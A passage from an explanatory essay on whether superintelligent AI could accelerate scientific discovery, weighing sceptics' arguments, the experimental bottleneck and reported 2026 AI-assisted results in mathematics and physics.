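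Feedback also matters for developing expertise. Chess masters and weather forecasters become very good because they soon find out whether they were right. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often don't find out, and Sotala cites research in which experience did little to improve their judgement. A machine in those fields would have the same problem, although it could study far more past cases.

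### Many kinds of intelligence

The draft chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* and Kevin Kelly's *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) both deny that intelligence is a single scale. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that future machines will think differently from people and outdo them in many respects, but that no single machine will do everything better.

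There is no single scale of intelligence, but the claim that machines could far exceed human intelligence doesn't depend on one. An adult is better than a toddler at arithmetic, planning and conversation, even though these are separate abilities. A superintelligence would have to be far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Squirrels' superior memory for where they buried acorns gives no reason to think this is impossible.

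Kelly also asks what evidence there is that people are not already at the maximum. Every physical quantity has a limit, he argues, so intelligence probably has one too. But a limit can be far away, as the physical limits on computation are. In October 2017, six months after Kelly's article, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to nil against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, yet their best play was well below what was possible. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can simulate it perfectly.

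### Environment and civilisation

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence develops in a particular body and environment and cannot be separated from them. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would not make the octopus a genius. Most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and institutions, so in his view civilisation solves hard problems, and no individual brain could design something much more intelligent than itself. He also pointed out that most people with very high IQs achieve nothing remarkable.

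Brains still matter when the environment is the same. Sotala cites Bostrom's example of animals that cannot acquire human abilities even with intensive human training. He also describes a study that has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able young Americans for decades. Among participants in the top 1 per cent of ability, 3.8 per cent of the lowest quarter later earned patents, compared with 7.5 per cent of the highest quarter. In a group selected for ability found in one person in 10,000, 19 per cent did. Differences in family and schooling may explain part of the gap, and four-fifths of even the most able group earned no patent, which fits Chollet's point. But there is no sign in these figures that extra ability stops being useful near the top of the human range.

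Civilisation is also less of an obstacle to machines than Chollet's argument suggests. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts with much of civilisation's knowledge. Millions of copies could divide up work and build on one another's results, as people do. The right comparison may then be between two civilisations, which is roughly what Genewein and colleagues have in mind when they require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of experts.

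### The no-free-lunch theorems

In a 2017 essay, later republished in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel distinguished a "deistic" view of intelligence from an "evolutionary" one. On the deistic view, intelligence can be increased until it reaches something like omniscience. On the evolutionary view, each mind is adapted to its own niche, and getting better in one niche makes it worse in another. Hoel compares superintelligence to an imaginary organism that evolution could never produce, one that tolerates more heat than deep-sea bacteria, reproduces faster than any microbe and hunts better than a pack of orcas.

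In support he cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. For example, if three boxes each contain either a coin or nothing, there are 2³ = 8 ways to fill them. If someone opens the first box and finds a coin, four fillings are still possible. Two of these have a coin in the second box and two have one in the third, so neither box is a better choice. The same is true if the first box is empty. Averaged over all eight fillings, every rule for choosing the next box does equally well. Wolpert and Macready proved the same for any finite search problem and any two methods that never check the same place twice.

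The result depends on giving every possible filling the same weight. Most long lists of coins and gaps have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the list. In a world drawn at random from all the possibilities, what someone has seen would almost never help them guess what comes next.

The actual world is full of patterns. If the fruit on one branch is ripe, the fruit on the next branch probably is too, and a method that uses such patterns will beat one that ignores them. Wolpert and Macready's finding that no method is better than any other depends on treating all problems alike. Legg and Hutter instead give more weight to simple worlds, and they find a best possible agent. The theorems therefore do not rule out a mind that is better than people at nearly everything people care about.

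Hoel accepts that the theorems ignore how likely each problem is. He relies instead on the looser principle that every improvement makes something else worse. One of his readers replied that people are better than lizards at a huge range of problems, so minds can improve in many ways at once before the trade-offs begin. Software can also rearrange itself for each task, which an animal's body cannot do. With a fixed amount of computing power, a specialised program will probably still beat a general one at its speciality. But a superintelligence only has to beat people, and it could use the specialised program as a tool.

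### The sceptics' claims in late 2026

The leading AI systems are less specialized than those Hoel described in 2017. He cited game-playing programs that did well at some video games and badly at others, and described a world in which one AI flew the plane and another filtered the email. Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI's models have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and have found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. They also cite a 500,000-line program that was translated with AI into another programming language in under two weeks. Much of this evidence comes from the developers themselves, but the systems have improved at mathematics without getting worse at programming. Hoel has since added a note conceding that single agents now do well at many tasks. He expects human-level general AI in his lifetime but still thinks superintelligence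 is impossible.

Later evidence also weakens Kelly's claim that there was "zero evidence" of exponential improvement. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which found accelerating performance on many benchmarks, and they infer that abilities have recently grown faster than linearly. Kelly's point that intelligence has no agreed unit is stronger. Without one, nobody can say whether a gain in test scores means a system has become twice as intelligent. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether tenfold increases in computing power will bring exponential or only steady gains.

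Kelly's prediction that no single machine would do everything better than people was still correct in late 2026, because even the best models had uneven abilities. Genewein and colleagues name continual learning (learning after training has finished), very long tasks and reliable planning as weak points. These may be temporary faults of current designs, and Kelly's argument doesn't show that they are permanent.

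Kelly and Chollet both object that a mind has to learn from the world as well as think about it, and this objection has held up better than the others. AlphaGo Zero could generate all the experience it needed because the rules of Go are known exactly. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a living cell, so a machine may have to observe cells as they age to learn how aging works.

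## How much discovery needs experiment as well as thought

The discovery premise is easiest to accept for mathematics, where a proof settles a question without any measurement. It is harder to accept for living cells, because a convincing theory about them can still be wrong. People who accept the premise for every field think a very intelligent mind could work out most of what it needs from existing observations.

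### Physics from a few pictures

The best-known argument for this view is a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every second, and each becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People treat the changes as a string of binary digits and try to explain them:

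1. Each group of 32 bits resembles the next, and the pattern roughly repeats after 512 groups. The researchers conclude that the bits form a grid 512 cells wide.
2. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. Two theories survive years of study. On one, the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. On the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules.
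3. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Small movements of the five-dimensional objects would explain it, but none of the leading automaton theories would.
4. The third grid, after another ten years, shows how the movements speed up or slow down, and the physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

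Simple counting supports him up to a point. Picking one hypothesis out of 2ⁿ equally likely ones takes n bits of evidence, so twenty bits are enough for about a million hypotheses. A single grid in the story holds more than four million bits, and the basic equations of physics fit on a few pages. If every bit helped to tell the candidates apart, one grid would be more than enough to identify the right equations.

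Most bits don't help, because many different laws predict the same picture. If the film shows the apple at heights y₀, y₁ and y₂, in frames a time τ apart, its average acceleration is

a = (y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀)/τ²

Three frames cannot show that the acceleration is constant, since any three heights fit a curve with constant acceleration. A fourth frame would test this, but countless laws would fit all four frames and predict different heights in the fifth. Preferring simple laws leaves far fewer candidates, though it can also lead to the wrong one.

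Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's are an example. Once the film has fixed the local strength of gravity, their predictions for an apple that falls one metre differ by a fraction of about v²/c², where v is the apple's final speed and c is the speed of light. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of a metre, less than the width of a proton. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of any data on the odds between two theories A and B:

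P(A | data) / P(B | data) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(data | A) / P(data | B))

Both theories give the film practically the same probability, so the last factor is 1 and the odds do not change. An observer would have to look at something else, such as Mercury, because watching the apple more carefully would not help. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained the excess.

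Einstein's achievement also supports Yudkowsky, because the observation was more than fifty years old and physicists lacked a theory to explain it. But Yudkowsky's story also shows why new data matter. The best minds on Earth had ten years to study the first grid and could not eliminate the automaton theories, which were then ruled out by the first 128 bits of the second grid.

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, used existing papers to come up with the idea of treating Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, with fish oil. One set of papers linked the syndrome to thick blood, and another reported that fish oil makes blood thinner, but hardly anyone had read both. A small clinical trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped some patients. A machine that had read every paper might find thousands of such connections in a day, but someone would still have to run trials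 to find out which ones were true.

### The Riemann hypothesis

By late 2026 there was much better evidence about what machines could discover by thought alone. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly one-half. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the standard estimate. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most 2.2 × 10¹², or about one part in eight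 billion.

Computers had already checked trillions of zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and every one fitted the Riemann hypothesis. But the function has infinitely many zeros, so no amount of checking could prove the hypothesis.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note on his website that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, the company's AI model. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), he had worked on it with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. He released the claimed proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the code as 175,187 files containing around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

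The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, in the way that (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats. If it is zero m times at each of N solutions, then N × m ≤ d, so N is at most d/m.

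Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root, because the idea relies on calculus. The new proof instead uses a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge chose the general approach and credits Claude with several of the crucial steps, including the length of the chain. Mint (2026) quotes his remark that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also admitted his own account of Claude's part "might make zero sense". The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what Claude could do with an expert to guide it than of what it could have done alone.

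### What the checks established

Lean checks proofs with a small core program, the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. But people had to confirm for themselves that the theorem Lean had checked was the famous one, because the kernel cannot check that.

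*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year before the proof appeared. Alpöge's final theorem uses Mathlib's definition, and volunteers confirmed that he had not altered the library files.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed the certification. Volunteers had run the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished his own check the same day. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and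 that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Maier noted that a few of the longest runs were unfinished on 22 November, though no check had rejected the proof. The communities' certificate covers Riemann's original hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a generalised version about Dirichlet L-functions, which govern, for example, how many primes end in 7. Rubinstein's check covered that version too.

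On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines and the other of about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein checked the 76,000-line version the next day and found no errors. It also corrects a claim that many newspapers repeated, that a prose version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge, who had written this, said on 23 November that it had been a joke and apologised.

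### What people do not yet understand

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, said mathematicians knew it was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is" (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). Rubinstein has been writing an explanation with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements that it doesn't prove outright.

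Others have made faster progress writing out the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two versions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the writing, and nobody had fully reviewed either version. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account of the central argument. But according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medal winner, still thought in December that no human fully understood the proof.

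Nobody yet knows how much new mathematics Claude invented, either. In March 2026 Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Maynard thought it too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. Either answer would support the discovery premise to some extent. If Claude created new theory, machines can do the part of mathematics that people considered most creative. If it mostly combined known results, people had failed for decades to use what they already knew, which is Yudkowsky's point about Einstein.

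The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", as The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports. The institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so an award is unlikely before late 2028.

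### Other results in mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved another of the institute's seven prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids move. The question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a flow that does, and that writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The flow depends on a smooth outside force, which the official statement of the problem allows.

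Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but that it would not rush its review. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University says that the agents followed an approach that other mathematicians had developed over many years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on unpublished work by him and Alpöge, which the company denies doing. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports that researchers have less confidence in this proof than in the Riemann one.

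Buckmaster and Alpöge went further on 20 November, when they posted a paper that claims a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release, and nobody can fully check the result without it.

On 6 October OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results among them. One was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Many manuscripts have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

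This progress surprised people who follow the subject closely. Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the prize problems by the end of 2026. The mathematician Alain Connes called the prize problems "totally inaccessible to computers" in 2000, according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

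For each of these results, a computer could also test a proposed proof in hours or days, with a practically certain verdict, and try another if it failed. Most scientific problems don't allow this. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the same methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, the pace of discovery in other fields will depend largely on how long their tests take.

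### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part matters. If a fraction p of the time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of them spent on thinking and six on experiments. A machine that thinks ten times faster cuts the four years to about five months, so the project takes 6.4 years. A machine that thinks infinitely fast cuts the project to six years, which is only 1.67 times faster than the original ten, and almost all of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. Faster thinking alone could make the project ten times faster only if thinking took up at least nine of the ten years.

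This is the experimental bottleneck, the limit on the pace of discovery set by how long tests, measurements and construction take. The calculation assumes that the experiments stay the same, but a more intelligent researcher might need fewer.

### Luuk's limit on better guesses

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, has tried to calculate how much that would help. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, imagines a researcher who picks one hypothesis at a time from a pool and tests it. A fraction r of the pool is productive. With probability β the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore β + (1 − β)r. If two researchers have intelligence βh and βl, the more intelligent one makes progress faster by a factor of

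M = (βh + (1 − βh)r) / (βl + (1 − βl)r)

With βh = 0.9, βl = 0.1 and r = 0.01, M is 0.901/0.109, or about 8.3. As r falls towards zero, M approaches βh/βl, which is 9. Luuk concludes that the advantage cannot exceed this ratio, however hard the problem is.

He also simulated researchers working through a hundred linked discoveries. Between these two levels of intelligence, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. When each test took a hundred times longer, even a researcher who chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 when tests were quick. Delays for official permission cut the advantage further, in one case from 8.6 to 2.8.

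The size of the limit depends heavily on how good people already are. A value of 0.1 for βl means that human scientists pick the best available hypothesis at least one time in ten, and nobody has measured whether they do. The table gives M for βh = 0.9 and two possible human levels:

| Productive share of hypotheses (r) | M if βl = 0.1 | M if βl = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
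| 0.01 | 8.3 | 45 |
| Close to 0 | 9 | 90 |

In some fields, the current success rate gives a better estimate of the limit. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials eventually wins approval, so even someone who always chose drugs that worked would make those trials at most about ten times more productive.

Luuk also assumes that a test takes the same time no matter who designs it, but intelligence helps researchers design quicker tests. If the more intelligent researcher finds a blood marker that shows in a month what a trial would show in ten, that tenfold gain multiplies the researcher's other advantage, raising it from 8.3 to 83.

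The assumption that researchers only choose from a given pool is even harder to defend. Nobody had proposed general relativity in 1900, so a physicist who could only choose among existing hypotheses would never have reached it. A good experiment can also test many hypotheses at once. Finding the right one among a thousand possibilities takes about 500 tests on average if they are checked one by one, but only ten if each test can be designed to eliminate half of those that remain. This fiftyfold improvement grows with the number of possibilities.

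Luuk's formula does not limit what intelligence can do in general, but his simulations support the more modest conclusion that progress can be slow even with a large advantage over people. A researcher who needs only ten tests will take ten years if each test takes a year and depends on the result of the last.

### Amodei's tenfold forecast

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei borrows from economics to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence adds when everything else stays fixed. An air force, for example, needs both pilots and planes, and more pilots are of little use once the planes run out. He lists five things that could limit what extra intelligence adds: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects most of these, with the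 exception of the laws of physics, to matter less over time, because an intelligent system would look for ways around them.

For biology, he predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, about a tenfold speed-up. He argues that most progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as new ways to read or edit genes, and that talented people often make several of them. Some discoveries also came later than they had to. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He did not predict a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

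The forecast starts from the arrival of powerful AI, which Amodei thought could come as early as 2026, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. The forecast speed-up is also larger than faster thinking alone could produce under Amdahl's law. In the ten-year project, faster thinking would still leave six years of experiments, and a tenfold speed-up would require cutting those six years to one.

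### Ways around the bottleneck

Choosing experiments better can reduce the time they take. In the spring of 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial compared several Covid-19 treatments at once with a single group of patients who received the usual care. About three months after the first patient joined, it showed that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. But the researchers counted deaths over 28 days, so even a perfect design could not have produced that result in a week.

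Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can find in minutes a structure that might take a laboratory months to determine. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. Where the rules are unknown and no such data exist, people have to take the measurements first.

Parallel laboratories, including automated ones, help most when experiments don't depend on one another. A thousand independent month-long tests can all finish in a month. Parallel laboratories can also speed up dependent experiments, but only by running more of them. If each experiment has two possible results, laboratories can run the follow-up to each result without waiting to learn which one occurs. Three rounds then finish in the time of one, but they take 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments instead of three.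 The total roughly doubles with each added round, so running 24 rounds at once would take almost 17 million experiments. Running rounds at once is impossible when a later experiment needs something physical from an earlier one, such as a grown animal or a working machine.

Together these methods could make Amodei's forecast come true for some projects. Suppose the six years of experiments consist of 24 rounds of three months each. Better choices might halve the rounds to twelve. Running them three at a time would reduce the twelve to four, which take one year. If thinking takes almost no time, the ten-year project then takes about one year. A hundredfold speed-up would mean finishing in about five weeks, which is less than half the length of a single experiment.

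## Unsolved problems in physics

A machine that reasoned far better than people but still had to wait for experiments would make much faster progress on some open problems in physics than on others. Physicists already have the right equations for some of these problems but cannot work out what follows from them. Other problems remain open because physicists lack the measurements that would show which equations are right. A few problems combine both difficulties.

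### What stands in the way

Turbulence, the swirling motion of fast-moving water and air, is mainly a mathematical problem. Physicists have had the equations since the nineteenth century. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p, constant density ρ and viscosity ν, the Navier–Stokes equations include

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p/ρ + ν∇²u

The second term in the Navier–Stokes equations describes how the flow carries itself along, and it makes large eddies break up into smaller ones. A simulation that follows every eddy needs roughly Re^(9/4) grid points, where Re, the Reynolds number, compares the fluid's momentum with its viscosity. For the air around an airliner, Re is about 10⁸, so the simulation needs about 10¹⁸ points, thousands of times more than the largest supercomputers can hold in memory. The Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI claimed in September gives engineers no quicker way to calculate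 drag. A cleverer mathematician might find one without new measurements.

Dark matter is a problem of missing data. A star in a circular orbit of radius r moves at a speed of about v = √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass inside the orbit. Far from a galaxy's bright centre, v should therefore fall as r grows. In most spiral galaxies it stays nearly constant, so M must keep rising in proportion to r, even though larger orbits enclose little more visible matter. From this and other evidence, astronomers conclude that the universe contains about five times as much unseen matter as ordinary matter. But they can infer from its gravity only where the dark matter is and how much there is, not what it is made of. Candidates range from particles some 10²⁷ times lighter than an electron to black holes, and a minority of physicists would change the law of gravity instead.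 A superintelligence could design better detectors or notice a signal people had missed in old data, but if no existing data contain the answer, someone would still have to build the detectors and wait for results.

High-temperature superconductivity involves both difficulties. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how this happens in ordinary metals a few degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in a copper oxide at a higher temperature than their theory had led people to expect. Related compounds now superconduct at up to about 135 kelvin at normal pressure, and physicists still disagree about why.

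In the Hubbard model, the simplest model of these materials, electrons hop between the sites of a grid and repel each other when two share a site. Each site can be empty, hold one electron of either spin, or hold two electrons, so N sites have 4ᴺ possible arrangements. A ten-by-ten grid has 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Even with an exact solution, only experiments could show whether the model includes everything that matters in a real crystal. Chemists can search for better superconductors in the meantime, as they did before anyone had a theory.

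### Quantum gravity and the Planck energy

General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and quantum mechanics describes matter and the other known forces. Physicists can combine the two at low energies by treating gravity as an exchange of particles called gravitons. The strength of gravity between two colliding particles with energy E is then roughly (E/E_P)², where the Planck energy is

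E_P = √(ħc⁵/G) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV

A precise calculation in quantum gravity adds corrections in powers of the ratio of the particles' energy to the Planck energy. Some of these corrections are infinite, and to absorb the infinities physicists have to introduce new constants whose values can only be measured. Each further level of precision needs more of these constants. At low energies the corrections are too small to matter, but near the Planck energy they all matter and the method predicts nothing.

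The Planck energy is about two billion joules, roughly the energy in a car's full tank of petrol, but an experiment would have to concentrate it in a single collision between two particles. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the most powerful accelerator in the world, collides protons at 13,600 GeV. The Planck energy is higher by a factor of

1.2 × 10¹⁹ / 13,600 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁴

or about 10¹⁵. With magnets of a given strength, the energy of the protons in a ring is proportional to the ring's size. The collider's ring is 27 kilometres around, so a Planck-energy ring with the same magnets would measure about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ kilometres, or 2,500 light years, around. Even this is too optimistic, because the protons would radiate their energy away long before they completed a lap.

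A superintelligence would look for a better accelerator design, and people have already found some. In 2007 physicists at the SLAC laboratory in California used a wave in a plasma to add about 42 GeV to some electrons over 85 centimetres, a rate of roughly 50 GeV per metre. Two straight accelerators that sustained this rate and fired their beams at each other would need a combined length of about 26 light years to reach the required energy. That is a hundredfold improvement on the ring, but still six times the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun.

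### Several theories for the same data

Philosophers call a choice between theories underdetermined when all the available evidence fits more than one of them. In string theory, the basic objects are tiny vibrating strings instead of point particles. Loop quantum gravity quantises geometry, so that areas come in discrete steps. Both are meant to agree with general relativity at every energy people can reach, and where they do, existing measurements cannot distinguish between them.

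Neither string theory nor loop quantum gravity is mathematically complete. According to *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), string theory's standard expansion doesn't fully define its predictions, and loop quantum gravity hasn't been shown in general to reproduce Einstein's equations. A superintelligence might complete both theories, but physicists would still have no measurement to choose between them. Gravity may not even be quantum. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London has proposed a theory in which space and time stay classical and only matter obeys quantum mechanics.

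The physicist and blogger Hontas Farmer (2026) concludes in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* that a mathematically consistent theory may describe "a perfectly coherent universe that is simply not this one". An AI system might produce a better candidate theory than people have, but testing it would still require observations that nobody has made yet.

One reply is that requiring consistency can rule out almost every possible theory. In 1928 Paul Dirac looked for an equation for the electron that obeyed both quantum mechanics and special relativity. The one he found led him to predict antimatter, which Carl Anderson observed in 1932. If someone proved that only one consistent theory of quantum gravity reduces to known physics at low energies, people would have a strong reason to believe it even without a Planck-energy collider. But consistency has also supported a theory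 that failed. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow combined three of the four known forces into one elegant theory, SU(5). Its simplest version implied that protons decay after about 10³⁰ years on average. In the 1980s physicists watched thousands of tonnes of water for decaying protons and saw none. String theory has a different problem, since it appears to permit an enormous number of possible universes with different particles and forces.

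Indirect evidence is a better reply, because nature sometimes magnifies tiny effects. In some proposals, light of higher energy travels slightly slower, by a fraction roughly equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a 31 GeV photon from an explosion about seven billion light years away. The photon had about 10⁻¹⁸ of the Planck energy, but over such a distance the effect should have delayed it by roughly a second. It arrived less than a second after the explosion began, and the Fermi team ruled out the simplest versions of the idea. The observation did not help decide between string theory and loop quantum gravity, because neither firmly predicts such a delay.

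Laboratory experiments may also help. In 2017 two groups of physicists proposed placing two tiny masses side by side to see whether gravity alone could entangle them (link their quantum states). Entanglement would be strong evidence against theories in which gravity is classical, including Oppenheim's, but it would not identify the right quantum theory of gravity. A superintelligence might think of many more such tests, but nobody knows whether enough of them exist.

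### The calculations AI solved in 2026

AI can contribute to physics in three ways. It can solve a calculation, deriving a result from equations that physicists already study. It can help produce a candidate theory, which proposes new equations for nature. And it can help produce a confirmed theory, whose predictions have matched measurements that could have contradicted them. Most of the AI results of 2026 are solved calculations.

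An early case concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI, invited his former supervisor, Andrew Strominger of Harvard, to test the company's models on a hard problem. Strominger chose one that had stalled his collaboration. It involved a type of gluon collision that physicists had generally assumed had zero probability. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an unreleased model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing it up. Lupsasca called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI.

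The next result concerned jamming, in which loosely packed grains lock into a rigid mass when squeezed. Near the jamming point, the number of very weak contact forces f between grains varies as f^θ, and the number of very small gaps h varies as h^(−α). In 2014 Francesco Zamponi, the future Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and three colleagues calculated these exponents for spheres in infinitely many dimensions, where the mathematics is simpler. Their theory contained two numbers, a = 0.29213… and b = 0.70787…, that seemed to add up to exactly 1, but nobody could prove that they did. If the sum is exactly 1, then α = 1/(2 + θ), a relation that other physicists had derived separately from an argument about mechanical stability.

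Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, report a proof that they obtained with Anthropic's Claude in a conversation of 40 prompts. They first asked the model to solve the equations numerically, and requested a proof only at the end. The proof combines the equations into

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K

where c is a third exponent and D, N and K are integrals over the same solution. The packing is only just stable, and this condition makes D equal to 2N. The left side is then zero. Since K is positive, a + b must be 1.

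Parisi and Zamponi write that one version of the model, Opus 4.7, "essentially derived the proof by itself", though they had to point out inconsistencies in an early draft. They checked the proof, and it has since appeared in a physics journal. The proof takes the equations of the 2014 theory as given, including some steps that rest on numerical evidence. This is a good example of a problem blocked by mathematics, since experts had the equations and the probable answer for over a decade.

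The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, is another solved calculation. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question by consulting its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that such a polynomial always has an influential variable, meaning an input bit that noticeably changes the probability when flipped. If so, an ordinary computer could imitate the quantum computer on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential bit and fixing its value.

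Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proves that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 and variance of at least ε has a variable whose influence is at least (ε/d)⁷. Here influence means the average squared change in the polynomial when the bit flips. To estimate the quantum computer's probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, an ordinary computer needs at most

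(4T)⁸ ε⁻¹⁴ δ⁻⁸

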